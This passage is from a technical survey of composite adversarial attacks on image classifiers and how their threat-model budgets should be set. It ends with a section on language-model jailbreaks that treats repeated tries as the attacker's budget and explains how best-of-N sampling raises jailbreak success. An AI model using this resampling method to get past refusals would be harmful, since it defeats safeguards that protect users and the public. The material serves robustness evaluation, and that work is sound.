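Mao and colleagues' most striking result comes from a contest that sets no global limit on the change to an image. A model must tell birds from bicycles, and the attacker may submit any image that people still recognise. They tested the two leading defences against 19 attacks: 17 common image corruptions at the mildest severity, a search over 125 rotations and shifts, and a noise attack with a budget of 16/255. Both defences kept nearly 100% accuracy against each attack on its own, but the best chains of these attacks cut accuracy to about zero on the 250 test images.

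The chain the search selected applies fog twice and then adds the noise with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of slightly altered images. The fog does not depend on the model. Mao and colleagues show four other strong chains, such as contrast followed by fog or fog followed by zoom blur, and all four also end with SPSA.

None of the 19 single-attack sets includes noise on a doubly fogged image. The single-attack tests allowed either mild fog or noise on a clean photograph, so the new errors do not contradict the earlier figures of nearly 100%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences "are severely overfitting to the single test attackers". That reasonably describes how poorly the robustness carries over to combinations, but their experiment does not show how much each part of the combination contributes. It would help to test noise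 after a single layer of fog, and also a single layer of fog as dense as the two together, without noise.

The result also depends on whether people can still see the bird. The contest requires a panel of human judges to agree on the label. Mao and colleagues argue that their images remain clear, and support this with examples rather than ratings. The accuracy figure cannot show whether the object is still visible. A model that guesses between two classes would be right half the time, but an attacker who tunes noise against the model can push its accuracy to zero even when the fog has hidden the object.

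### Rotation followed by one gradient step

To motivate their method, Mao and colleagues compare an ensemble of two attacks with a chain of the same two. One is a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, and the other is FGSM, a single-step noise attack. They report that running FGSM after the spatial attack achieves a "26% higher error rate" than the ensemble. This could mean 26 percentage points or 26% more errors. If the ensemble's error rate were 50%, the chain's would be 76% on the first reading and 63% on the second.

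They attribute the gain to complementary attacks, with the first moving the image close to the decision boundary and the second starting from there. This explains chains inside one ball well, since a better starting point is their only advantage. But the ensemble of rotation and noise searches the union of two sets, while the chain searches their full-budget composition. Rowe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost up to 35.6 points when the set changed from a union to a full-budget composition. The 26% could therefore come mostly or entirely from the larger set.

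FGSM also separates the effects poorly because it takes only one gradient step. A stronger noise attack might break many images that FGSM misses, both with and without the rotation, which could increase or decrease the difference between chain and ensemble.

### Colour changes combined with noise

Laidlaw and Feizi combined attacks in this way in 2019. Their colour attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function to every pixel's colour, so pixels of the same colour always change identically. The function must also change similar colours similarly. They combined it with ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 and a flow attack, which displaces pixels, and tuned the parameters of all the attacks at once.

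The table shows the accuracy that two CIFAR-10 networks kept, one trained with TRADES against noise only and the other against all three attacks combined.

| Attack | TRADES | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| Noise | 53.6% | 7.3% |
| Flow | 26.6% | 3.5% |
| Colour and noise | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| Colour and flow | 17.5% | 3.3% |
| Flow and noise | 8.6% | 3.7% |
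| All three | 5.7% | 3.6% |

For the TRADES network, combining colour and noise broke images that neither attack broke alone. The colour attack removed 25.2 points of accuracy and the noise attack removed 30.8. Even if they had broken entirely different images, 28.4% would have survived both. Only 22.0% survived the combination, so at least 6.4 points of the fall come from images that neither attack broke alone. That figure could be as high as 31.6 points if the colour attack broke only images that noise also broke.

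This fits Laidlaw and Feizi's proof that the combination reaches images the separate attacks cannot reach. Part of the 6.4 points could still come from better search, if the separate attacks missed errors within their own sets.

The other network's results are less informative because the smaller attacks left it almost no accuracy to lose, which hides the effect of adding noise to the threat set. Laidlaw and Feizi's headline result is the 3.6% accuracy left by the three combined attacks, which they present as the lowest they know of after adversarial training. But the flow attack alone left 3.5%, and colour with flow left 3.3%. The three-attack set contains both of these smaller sets, so the true accuracy on it cannot exceed 3.3%, and the larger attack must have failed on some images where the smaller ones succeeded.

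They also compared attacks at equal visual distortion, measured with LPIPS, a neural-network image distance that matches human judgements fairly well. Combining colour and noise raised the error rate greatly while the distortion barely rose, and sometimes fell. This supports their view that the combination fools a model more often for the same visible distortion. It does not show that the combination searches the noise ball better, because the combined attack produces images outside that ball.

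### Six changes in a row

Hsiung and colleagues state the set effect in *CARBEN*, writing that their attack "expands the perturbable space of the image". In the main paper, they show how accuracy falls as the number of components grows. The table gives their ImageNet results for an ordinary network, a network trained with PGD against ℓ∞ noise, and a network trained with GAT. GAT, their own method, continues training an ℓ∞-robust network on composite examples.

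| Components of the attack | Ordinary | PGD-trained | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| Those four and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All five and ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Every row allows more images than the one above it, so the columns do not show an attack getting stronger on a fixed problem. For the PGD-trained network, hue causes the largest single drop, 24.3 points. The hue interval covers the whole colour wheel, so the attacker can turn a red object green or blue. Much of the fall from 62.4% to 2.8% depends on the choice of this one interval.

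The GAT network keeps more accuracy at every step, but Hsiung and colleagues trained it on these six components with these intervals. This robustness comes with lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, where the GAT network keeps 20.9%, compared with 28.9% for the PGD-trained one.

The arithmetic applied to Laidlaw and Feizi's results also works for the CIFAR-10 results. Among images that a PGD-trained network had classified correctly, hue alone broke 19.3%, saturation 2.6%, rotation 9.3%, brightness 11.7% and contrast 8.4%. These rates add up to 51.3%, so the separate attacks cannot have broken more than that between them. The composite of all five broke 75.5%, so at least 24.2% of the images were broken only by a combination. For the GAT network with the same architecture, the separate rates add up to 15.3% and the composite broke 19.8%, so at least 4.5% were broken only by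 a combination.

These minimums are good evidence of a set effect, because each separate attack tunes only one number and is unlikely to miss many errors. A fine grid of hue values or angles could check this with little compute. On ImageNet, the separate success rates for the PGD-trained network add up to 91.9%, more than the composite's 85.6%, so the argument gives no minimum.

### The order and the optimiser

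Hsiung and colleagues compare random and scheduled order, keeping the set fixed and changing the search. In both versions, the attacker may apply the six components in any of the 720 orders. The random version draws a new order in each round. The scheduled version gives every component a weight for every position in the chain and blends the components' outputs using these weights. It then measures how the model's error changes with each weight, updates the weights and converts them into a single order. Their evaluation allows at most five rounds.

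On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network kept 10.8% accuracy under the random version and 3.7% under the scheduled one. The 7.1-point difference comes from the search, and it persisted across ten repeated runs. Reporting 10.8% as the network's accuracy under the six-component threat model would therefore overestimate it by at least 7.1 points. Even 3.7% is an upper bound on that accuracy, because the scheduled version tries very few orders.

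The choice of optimiser matters even more than the order. Hsiung and colleagues normally tune the components one at a time, with ten gradient steps each. They also tried tuning all the strengths at once, which they call Ensemble-PGD although it is a composite attack. On the PGD-trained network, the six-component scheduled attack broke 95.8% of the initially correct images with separate tuning and 72.0% with joint tuning. Both versions searched the same set of perturbations, so an evaluator who used joint tuning would have missed successful attacks on almost a quarter of those images.

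The joint version failed the basic check that a larger budget should not make an attack less successful. In random order, it made the ordinary network misclassify 80.7% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. ℓ∞ noise alone, with 20 steps of PGD, made it misclassify all of them.

Separate tuning has a milder form of the same problem. On the GAT network, accuracy was 39.9% under the composite of hue, saturation and noise, but 38.7% under AutoAttack with noise alone. The composite threat model includes every noise-only perturbation, so true accuracy under it cannot exceed 38.7%. All four GAT networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison show this reversal, probably because the composite attack saves time by using a short PGD attack for its noise stage, while AutoAttack is much more thorough. Counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds on it would remove the reversal.

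### Does a low rank correlation reveal bias?

Hsiung and colleagues argue that evaluation within ℓp balls is biased and incomplete. To support this, they ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models on RobustBench by accuracy under AutoAttack and again under their composite attack. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for the full six-component attack with scheduled order.

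With only ten models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.35 to 0.8, so the two rankings could be unrelated or quite similar. Leading models also tend to have similar accuracy under AutoAttack, so small differences can change their order.

The papers also describe the 0.16 correlation differently. *CARBEN* reports it as the correlation between AutoAttack and the five-component attack without noise, while the later version of the main paper reports it as the correlation between random and scheduled order. The *CARBEN* reading is more plausible, because random and scheduled order rank the models almost identically in the main paper's own CIFAR-10 results. If the other reading were right, two searches of the same set would hardly agree on which models are robust, which would undermine the composite ranking itself.

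Even a precise low correlation would not show that AutoAttack's figures are biased. AutoAttack estimates accuracy inside a small noise ball, and the composite attack estimates accuracy under colour changes, rotation and noise. A model can do well on one and badly on the other while both estimates are correct. The *CARBEN* leaderboard contains clear examples:

| CIFAR-10 entry | AutoAttack | Five components | All six |
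|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Second entry | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Third entry | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The ranking under all six components is the exact reverse of the AutoAttack ranking. It is therefore fair to call an AutoAttack leaderboard incomplete if people read it as a measure of general robustness. The correlation is not evidence that the leaderboard is biased, because it doesn't show that AutoAttack measures accuracy incorrectly on the set it is meant to test.

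### Do real attackers combine changes?

*CARBEN* also gives a practical reason for composite evaluation. Hsiung and colleagues write that adjusting a camera's aperture may change a photograph's brightness, and that a lens filter may change its hue and saturation. They consider such changes closer to real conditions than small-norm noise.

The argument against restricting attacks to a union, where each image gets only one type of change, is strong. Someone who can edit an image file can both brighten it and add noise, and a photograph taken in poor light with a filter also has several changes at once.

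But the argument doesn't justify the particular threat model. Lens filters don't rotate every hue by up to half the colour wheel, and cameras don't apply six transformations in whichever order maximises a classifier's error. The examples describe accidental changes, for which average accuracy over likely conditions is more relevant than worst-case accuracy. They support including colour and brightness in the set, but don't establish how wide the intervals should be or whether a worst-case search is appropriate.

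### Composite evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Lyu and colleagues' 2026 attack on face-swapping software tunes its combination to do as much damage as possible. Several other recent evaluations test fixed or random combinations, so their accuracies measure something different from the worst-case results above.

The first baseline for a composite attack is the union of separate attacks, which can already lower accuracy far below the worst single attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) took a network trained against ℓ∞ noise and tested it on twelve attacks, never combining them on one image. The network's accuracy was 61.67% on average and 30.75% against the worst attack, but it classified only 13.2% of images correctly under all twelve. Comparing a composite result only with the worst single attack therefore overstates the effect of composition,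 because it includes losses that an ensemble of separate attacks would also have caused.

Budgets also vary between papers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws saturation and contrast factors between 0.1 and 1.9, while Hsiung and colleagues allow 0.7 to 1.3. Its brightness formula adds a value between 0.3 and 1.7, which is described in the text as a factor. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, adding that value would turn most images white, so the formula was probably meant to multiply by it. Two results for "colour perturbations" may therefore refer to different sets of perturbations.

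*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for interactions between changes. If a model is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another, and the failures are independent, it should be right 72% of the time under both. A lower figure shows that the changes interact. For the five separate attacks on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, this rule predicts that 57.7% of the initially correct images stay correctly classified, but only 24.5% did under the scheduled composite. A large shortfall is expected because an attacker who tunes the combination looks for settings that interact badly.

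Combinations are more predictable when nobody tunes the changes against the model. Arif and colleagues tested every combination of three or four changes, at six severity levels each, on five image and language tasks. They trained a simple statistical model on the results for single changes and pairs. It predicted average accuracy over regions of the larger combinations with an error below 7%, using 60 to 80% fewer model runs than exhaustive testing. In the region where all three changes were severe, the largest error was 10.9 points.

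*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the search problem by testing every combination of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation at six levels each, 1,296 in all, on 10,000 small ImageNet images. A fall in accuracy on this grid therefore cannot come from a better search. But each accuracy is measured with one combination applied to the whole test set. An attacker who could choose a different combination for each image would lower accuracy at least as much as the worst single combination, and usually more.

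They then looked for combinations that lower accuracy while keeping the images similar to the originals. They counted a combination as optimal if no other did at least as well on both goals and better on one. Twenty-seven combinations qualified, but which ones depended on the measure of similarity. With SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, six of the 27 used three or four changes at once. With KID, which compares whole collections of images, 16 of the 27 did.

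When Arif and colleagues searched only for the greatest loss of accuracy, they mostly found heavily degraded images and recovered much less of the optimal set. This is a reason for caution about Mao and colleagues' fog chains, because their unrestricted search also scored chains by accuracy alone.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests combinations of changes on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It records which kinds of change are present in each trial, then examines how often each kind and each pair occurs among the successful trials. This measures dependence between changes and involves no attacker.

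*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) ranks single changes by how much they harm a reference model, builds 15 combinations from the most harmful ones, and keeps three for comparing other models. The smallest combines noise in the robot's actions with a different starting position, and the largest combines eight changes, including lighting, background and image shifts. This selection makes the test harder but tailors it to the reference model's weaknesses, so a model with different weaknesses may look more robust than it would under combinations chosen against it. Mao and colleagues faced the same issue when they reused one attack chain on other networks, but searching afresh for each network lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average.

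## How should the budget of a composite threat model be set?

The composite evaluations described so far permit very different amounts of change. A new prediction counts against a model only if people would still give the altered image its original label. If fog hides a bird, or a hue shift makes a lemon look like a lime, the model's new answer may be correct. The budget has to rule out such images, which is harder for a combination of alterations than for each one alone.

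### The label has to survive

According to Croce and colleagues, researchers usually choose the perturbation set so that every image in it keeps the original image's true label. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier papers on the assumption that those budgets meet this condition.

Write $h(x')$ for the label that people give to an image, with one extra value for images in which they recognise no class. The condition is that $h(x')=y$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$. The share of test inputs that meet it is

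$$C(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=y_i\big].$$

This is the formula for true robust accuracy with people in place of the model. A perfect classifier, one that always answers as people would, therefore scores exactly $C(S)$, which can only stay the same or fall as the set grows. A model can score higher only by keeping the original label on images that people would label differently.

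### Six nearly harmless changes

Suppose a composite attack has six components, and each of them can change the right answer for 3% of images. If these 3% are independent of each other, the share of images that none of the six can affect is

$$0.97^6\approx 0.833.$$

If each of six components can change the correct answer for 3% of images, and these effects are independent, about 17% of images no longer have a guaranteed label and a perfect classifier would score about 83%. The loss would be only 3% if the components affected the same images, and 18% if they affected entirely different ones. To keep the total loss at 3% under independence, each component could change the answer for only about 0.5% of images.

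The 17% already applies to a union of sets, because an image is lost if any component can change its answer. Full-budget composition can add images whose answer no single component can change. Suppose an object is 30 levels brighter than its background on the 0 to 255 scale, and people can recognise it as long as the difference is at least 10. The attacker may multiply the contrast by 0.7 and add ℓ∞ noise of 8 levels, which can darken the object and brighten the background. The contrast change alone leaves a difference of 21 and the noise alone leaves at least 14, but together they can reduce it below 10.

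| What the attacker may do | Smallest difference left |
|---|---|
| Contrast only | 21 |
| Noise only | 14 |
| One budget, split between contrast and noise | 14 |
| Both, with re-projection to 8 levels around the original | 14 |
| Both at full budget | 5 |

Changing the contrast or adding noise leaves the object visible, but doing both hides it. An evaluator who tested them separately would find that neither ever changed a label.

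### Labels already change inside standard noise balls

Even a single noise ball can break the condition. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) looked for permitted changes to MNIST digits that change which digit people see. Their automated method takes a test digit, finds training digits of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly to align them with it, and moves the original as far towards the closest one as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

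Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

| Permitted change | Labels changed, automated | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The MNIST challenge uses the limit of 0.3. Since the automated method changed the label of 21 out of 100 random digits, robust accuracy on that set can be at most about 79%, with a 95% interval from roughly 70% to 86%. Yet the best attack on the challenge left the network with 88.00% accuracy. Training had made the network from Mądry's group ignore changes that alter the label people give. On the digits whose most common human label had changed at 0.3, it never agreed with people, while an ordinary network agreed in 33% of cases.

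A mathematical certificate doesn't prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers many altered images that people read as a different digit.

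MNIST budgets are unusually large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and misclassified 2,629 altered images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

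The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters had labelled it correctly, or if one had done so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had made these images look like another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

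If the raters would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict from how robust accuracy grows with training data and network size. But the attack didn't cause all of the raters' errors, because they also mislabelled some of the unaltered images. The study is small, and all three raters knew the research.

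The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. If ℓ∞ noise can change the correct answer for 7.3% of images and each of five other components can do so for 3%, again independently, a perfect classifier would score at most about 80%. The true ceiling could be lower, because AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not the raters.

Invalid images are also easier to find by attacking a robust network than a weak one. A weak network misclassifies images with faint noise that means nothing to people, whereas an attack on a robust network often has to change what the image shows. The problem therefore matters more as defences improve, even if the budget stays the same.

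### A full budget for each component

Full-budget composition is the simplest rule. It needs no common unit for degrees of rotation and levels of noise, and it includes every combination that the listed components can produce.

Jordan and colleagues justify such combinations by arguing that people who tolerate small noise and small rotations probably tolerate both together. The argument is reasonable for budgets far below the point where either change affects the label, but it fails when several components reduce the same margin, as in the contrast example. Hsiung and colleagues describe their composite images as semantically similar or natural-looking, but report no test with human raters. Their hue shifts are unlimited, so a hue shift alone could change the label of any class that people recognise by colour.

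The rule does not limit the total, so an evaluator can lower almost any model's accuracy by adding more components, each with a budget that looks modest. Repeating a component has the same effect, as with the PGD attack that restarted each round from its own output and reached a total perturbation close to 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, so the repeated PGD attack probably changed the images too much to assume that their original labels still applied.

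A developer can game the rule in the opposite direction by training a model on exactly the components and intervals in the test. The model may then look robust to combinations in general when it is robust only to those in the test.

### One budget split among the components

For norm balls, an affine combination protects the label fairly well. If people's judgement changed in proportion to the size of the perturbation, the averaging argument for linear classifiers would apply to them too, and no mixture could do more harm than the worst pure attack. The contrast example behaves this way, since every split of the budget leaves a difference of at least 14 levels, which is what noise alone leaves.

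The rule excludes many harmless images. With six components and equal shares, Hsiung and colleagues' intervals would allow a rotation of only 1.7 degrees and noise of 1.3 levels. A person can rotate a photograph by 5 degrees and also add faint noise. As Rowe and colleagues object, a real attacker doesn't have to trade one for the other.

The result also depends on the full budgets the evaluator starts from. A 30% share of a hue interval of ±180 degrees is still ±54 degrees, enough to turn red almost yellow. A wide interval for one component thus lets the attacker make a large change with a small share of the budget.

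### A cap on the distance from the original

An evaluator can limit how far the finished image may be from the original instead of limiting each component. The attacker may then use any number of stages in any order, and anyone with both images can check whether the attack stayed within the limit.

If the distance is a norm, this is re-projection, but norms are a poor measure of how different two images look. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image by one pixel is barely noticeable but causes a large change in any ℓp norm. A small norm cap therefore excludes most shifts and rotations, and a cap large enough to include them also allows changes to the image's true class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random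 noise of the same size looked insignificant. An attacker can exploit a norm cap by concentrating the whole budget on a small object.

A perceptual distance tries to come closer to human vision. To compute LPIPS, one passes both images through a neural network, normalises the internal signals at each layer and collects them in a long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, so a cap has the form

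$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS to test whether combined attacks are stronger at the same visible distortion. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against noise and flow together, then attacked it with several pairs of limits. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy and 1,000 times the average LPIPS distance of the attacked images.

| Noise limit (levels) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 |
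|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 |

Adding a flow of 0.4 pixels to the noise attack lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and the images were slightly closer to the originals on one similarity measure. SSIM, the other measure, also improved. Combining the two attacks at half of each budget gave an accuracy between those of the two attacks alone. The strongest combination distorted the images much more than noise alone, so the claim that combining attacks does more damage without more perceptual distortion holds only for some pairs of limits.

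These distances are averages over the images the attacks found, not upper limits. The set with 8 levels of noise and 0.4 pixels of flow contains the whole noise-only set, so its most distorted image must be at least as far from the original as the most distorted image in the noise-only set. The experiment supports combining a little flow with noise, but it doesn't show that every image in the larger set is as harmless as those in the noise-only set.

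In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues dropped the limits and looked for the smallest LPIPS distance at which an attack succeeded. Noise alone needed an average distance of 0.231, and noise with flow needed 0.158. Unlimited noise can turn an image into any other image, so it can also produce everything that noise with flow can. The distance therefore fell by about a third because describing the change partly as flow helped the optimiser find closer adversarial examples. Combining noise and flow enlarges the set of allowed images when each has its own limit, but under a common cap it only improves the search.

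### Does LPIPS match what people see?

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether people could see the difference between original and attacked ImageNet photographs. Crowdsourced participants saw the two images for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and said whether they were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

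The researchers tested seven attacks at three budgets each, including two of their own, PPGD and LPA. PPGD works like PGD with an LPIPS limit, and LPA adds a penalty to the attack's objective when the image exceeds the limit. The table shows how often participants noticed a difference.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
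| ℓ2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Flow | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Colour | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the older image classifier AlexNet, correlated strongly with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). The ℓ2 distance correlated less strongly than even a distance computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put noise, flow and colour attacks on a common scale. But the correlation compares averages over whole attacks, while a cap has to work for every image.

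A stronger search can also exploit differences between the metric and human vision. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS cap of 0.5, yet people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. LPA also had a higher attack success rate, 98.4% compared with 68.6%. Part of its advantage may come from images that are close in LPIPS but look different to people.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows how easily small changes can mislead it. In the test, a metric judged which of two distorted images was closer to a reference image. A one-pixel attack reversed the answer in 82% of cases for LPIPS with AlexNet, and in 18% for SSIM. This makes a hard LPIPS limit less trustworthy, although reversing a ranking is not the same as hiding a large change under a small distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes an adversarially robust replacement.

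The choice of network used to measure distance matters even without such an attack. In a self-bounded attack, the model under test also measures the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one ImageNet-100 network with a limit of 0.5 when AlexNet measured the distance and 0.25 when the network itself did, since AlexNet's distances were about twice as large. The tested network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 2.4% with AlexNet as the measure and 39.6% with its own. The two measures, with their limits, allow different sets of images, and a developer could get a flattering result by choosing the second. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore always use the same external network for evaluation unless they are comparing the two.

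A better metric cannot fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, nearest-neighbour classification would be perfect, so an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A useful approximation for small changes is much easier to build, but evaluators should expect any fixed cap to be too loose for some images and too strict for others.

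### Thresholds set by human judges

Human judges can check the label condition directly, as Morris and colleagues did when they set thresholds for synonym attacks. The judges can accept large visible changes, such as a red car repainted blue, that a small distance cap would exclude.

What the threshold means depends on the question the judges are asked. "Are these two images the same?" tests whether the change is visible, while "What does this image show?" tests whether the label survives. Viewing time and the motivation to look closely also matter, as Gilmer and colleagues note. A developer who wants a small perturbation set can show pairs side by side and ask whether they differ at all, while an attacker who wants a large one can ask only whether the altered image looks natural.

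Human checks also miss label changes when the search for them is weak. On MNIST, a person with an image editor changed far more labels than the automated method did within the same limit of 0.4. The share of labels that survive such a check is therefore an upper bound on the ceiling $C(S)$, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Judging only the images on which a model fails introduces another bias. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. This raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the raters never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. Some of those may also have lost their original label, in which case the network's predictions on them were wrong. The results on MNIST show that robust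 networks make this mistake. A fair filter would also have to remove invalid images that the network was credited with classifying correctly.

For a composite set, these problems suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose the components and provisional limits, and write down whether they may repeat.
2. Generate finished images with all components active, using attacks on the most robust models available and some alterations by hand that aim to change the label.
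3. Mix them with unaltered images and ask people who don't know the original labels what each image shows.
4. Reduce all the limits by a common factor until the share of changed labels is acceptably small, and repeat the test with new images.

If none of 100 randomly chosen images changes its label under a method of altering images, that method could still change the labels of about 3% of all images. Testing the finished combination matters most, because separate tests of the components can miss the compounded loss.

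### Is breadth worth the loss of a clean bound?

Gilmer and colleagues make the best-known case for broader threat models. They distinguish attackers by what they may submit:

- an image that people cannot tell from a given original
- any change to a given original that preserves its content
- any input that doesn't look suspicious
- any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement
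- any input at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need changes too small for a person to notice. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to watch the match. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Well over fifty defence papers nevertheless assumed an attacker who starts from a random test image and can change it only within a small ℓp budget.

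The pirate combines several visible changes, which no noise ball describes. Training results also support a broad threat model. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a network trained against ℓ∞ noise with one trained against a broad LPIPS set. Under ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 55.7% accuracy and the LPIPS-trained network kept 45.0%. When an image counted only if it survived all five of a set of attacks that included flow and colour, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 0.5% and the LPIPS-trained network kept 32.5%, although the latter had trained on none of the five. Dai and colleagues later improved this method's accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%.

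The clean bound still has practical advantages despite these results. Two laboratories can test the same ℓ∞ ball without agreeing on interpolation rules, judges or a reference network, and a third can prove a lower bound for it. Most importantly for composite attacks, a fixed set lets evaluators distinguish a better search from a larger set. An optimiser has no formula for enforcing "preserves the content", so each new attack may come with its own interpretation. Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to small ℓp changes is not sufficient, but regard it as necessary and as the most studied setting. Gilmer and colleagues themselves ask for threat models that are well defined and clearly stated.

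Adding six photo edits to a norm ball gives up the clean bound without necessarily making the threat model more realistic. A spammer draws a new picture instead of rotating an old one by up to 10 degrees, and a pirate has no reason to stay within an evaluator's saturation interval. The edits are justified when the evaluator can name an attacker who would combine them and has checked that the finished images still serve that attacker's purpose. For a copyright filter, cropping and re-filming meet this test, and viewers can judge whether the pirated match is still watchable. A fixed norm ball is better for comparing two CIFAR-10 training methods without a particular attacker in mind, provided the evaluator accounts for the norm ball's own ceiling of roughly 90%.

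## What counts as the perturbation set for a language model?

Chat models have no agreed equivalent of a norm ball. Changing one word of a prompt can make a harmless request harmful, and a completely rewritten prompt can still ask for the same thing. Boreiko and colleagues observe that research on images quickly settled on ℓp balls, whereas jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) "come in all shapes and sizes".

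For a language model, the attacker's allowance has to consist of the number of tries, the length and type of text, and the model settings that the attacker may change. The result also depends on who judges whether a response is a success. Combining several attack methods usually adds tries, because each method gets its own response from the model.

### Tries as a budget

For an image classifier, the number of attack steps belongs to the search, because extra steps can only find errors that already exist. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a request has any chance of success, an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed. The number of tries therefore has to be part of the threat model, as ε is for noise. Providers also limit the number of tries in practice, and *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues,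 2026) points to quotas, abuse detection and account suspensions.

If each try succeeds with chance $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries although no single try has become more effective.

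The formula applies to one request, not to an average over many. The table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 5% on one try.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 5% chance | Chances vary widely | 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% | 5% |

The middle column assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, with shape parameters α = 0.4 and β = 7.6. Most requests then have a chance near zero and a few have a large one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits such curves to real attacks and proves that, for large $K$, the share of requests that survive shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. With α = 0.4, making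 ten times as many tries leaves about 40% as many surviving requests.

Predicting the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request gave an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and requests.

### What a success rate estimates

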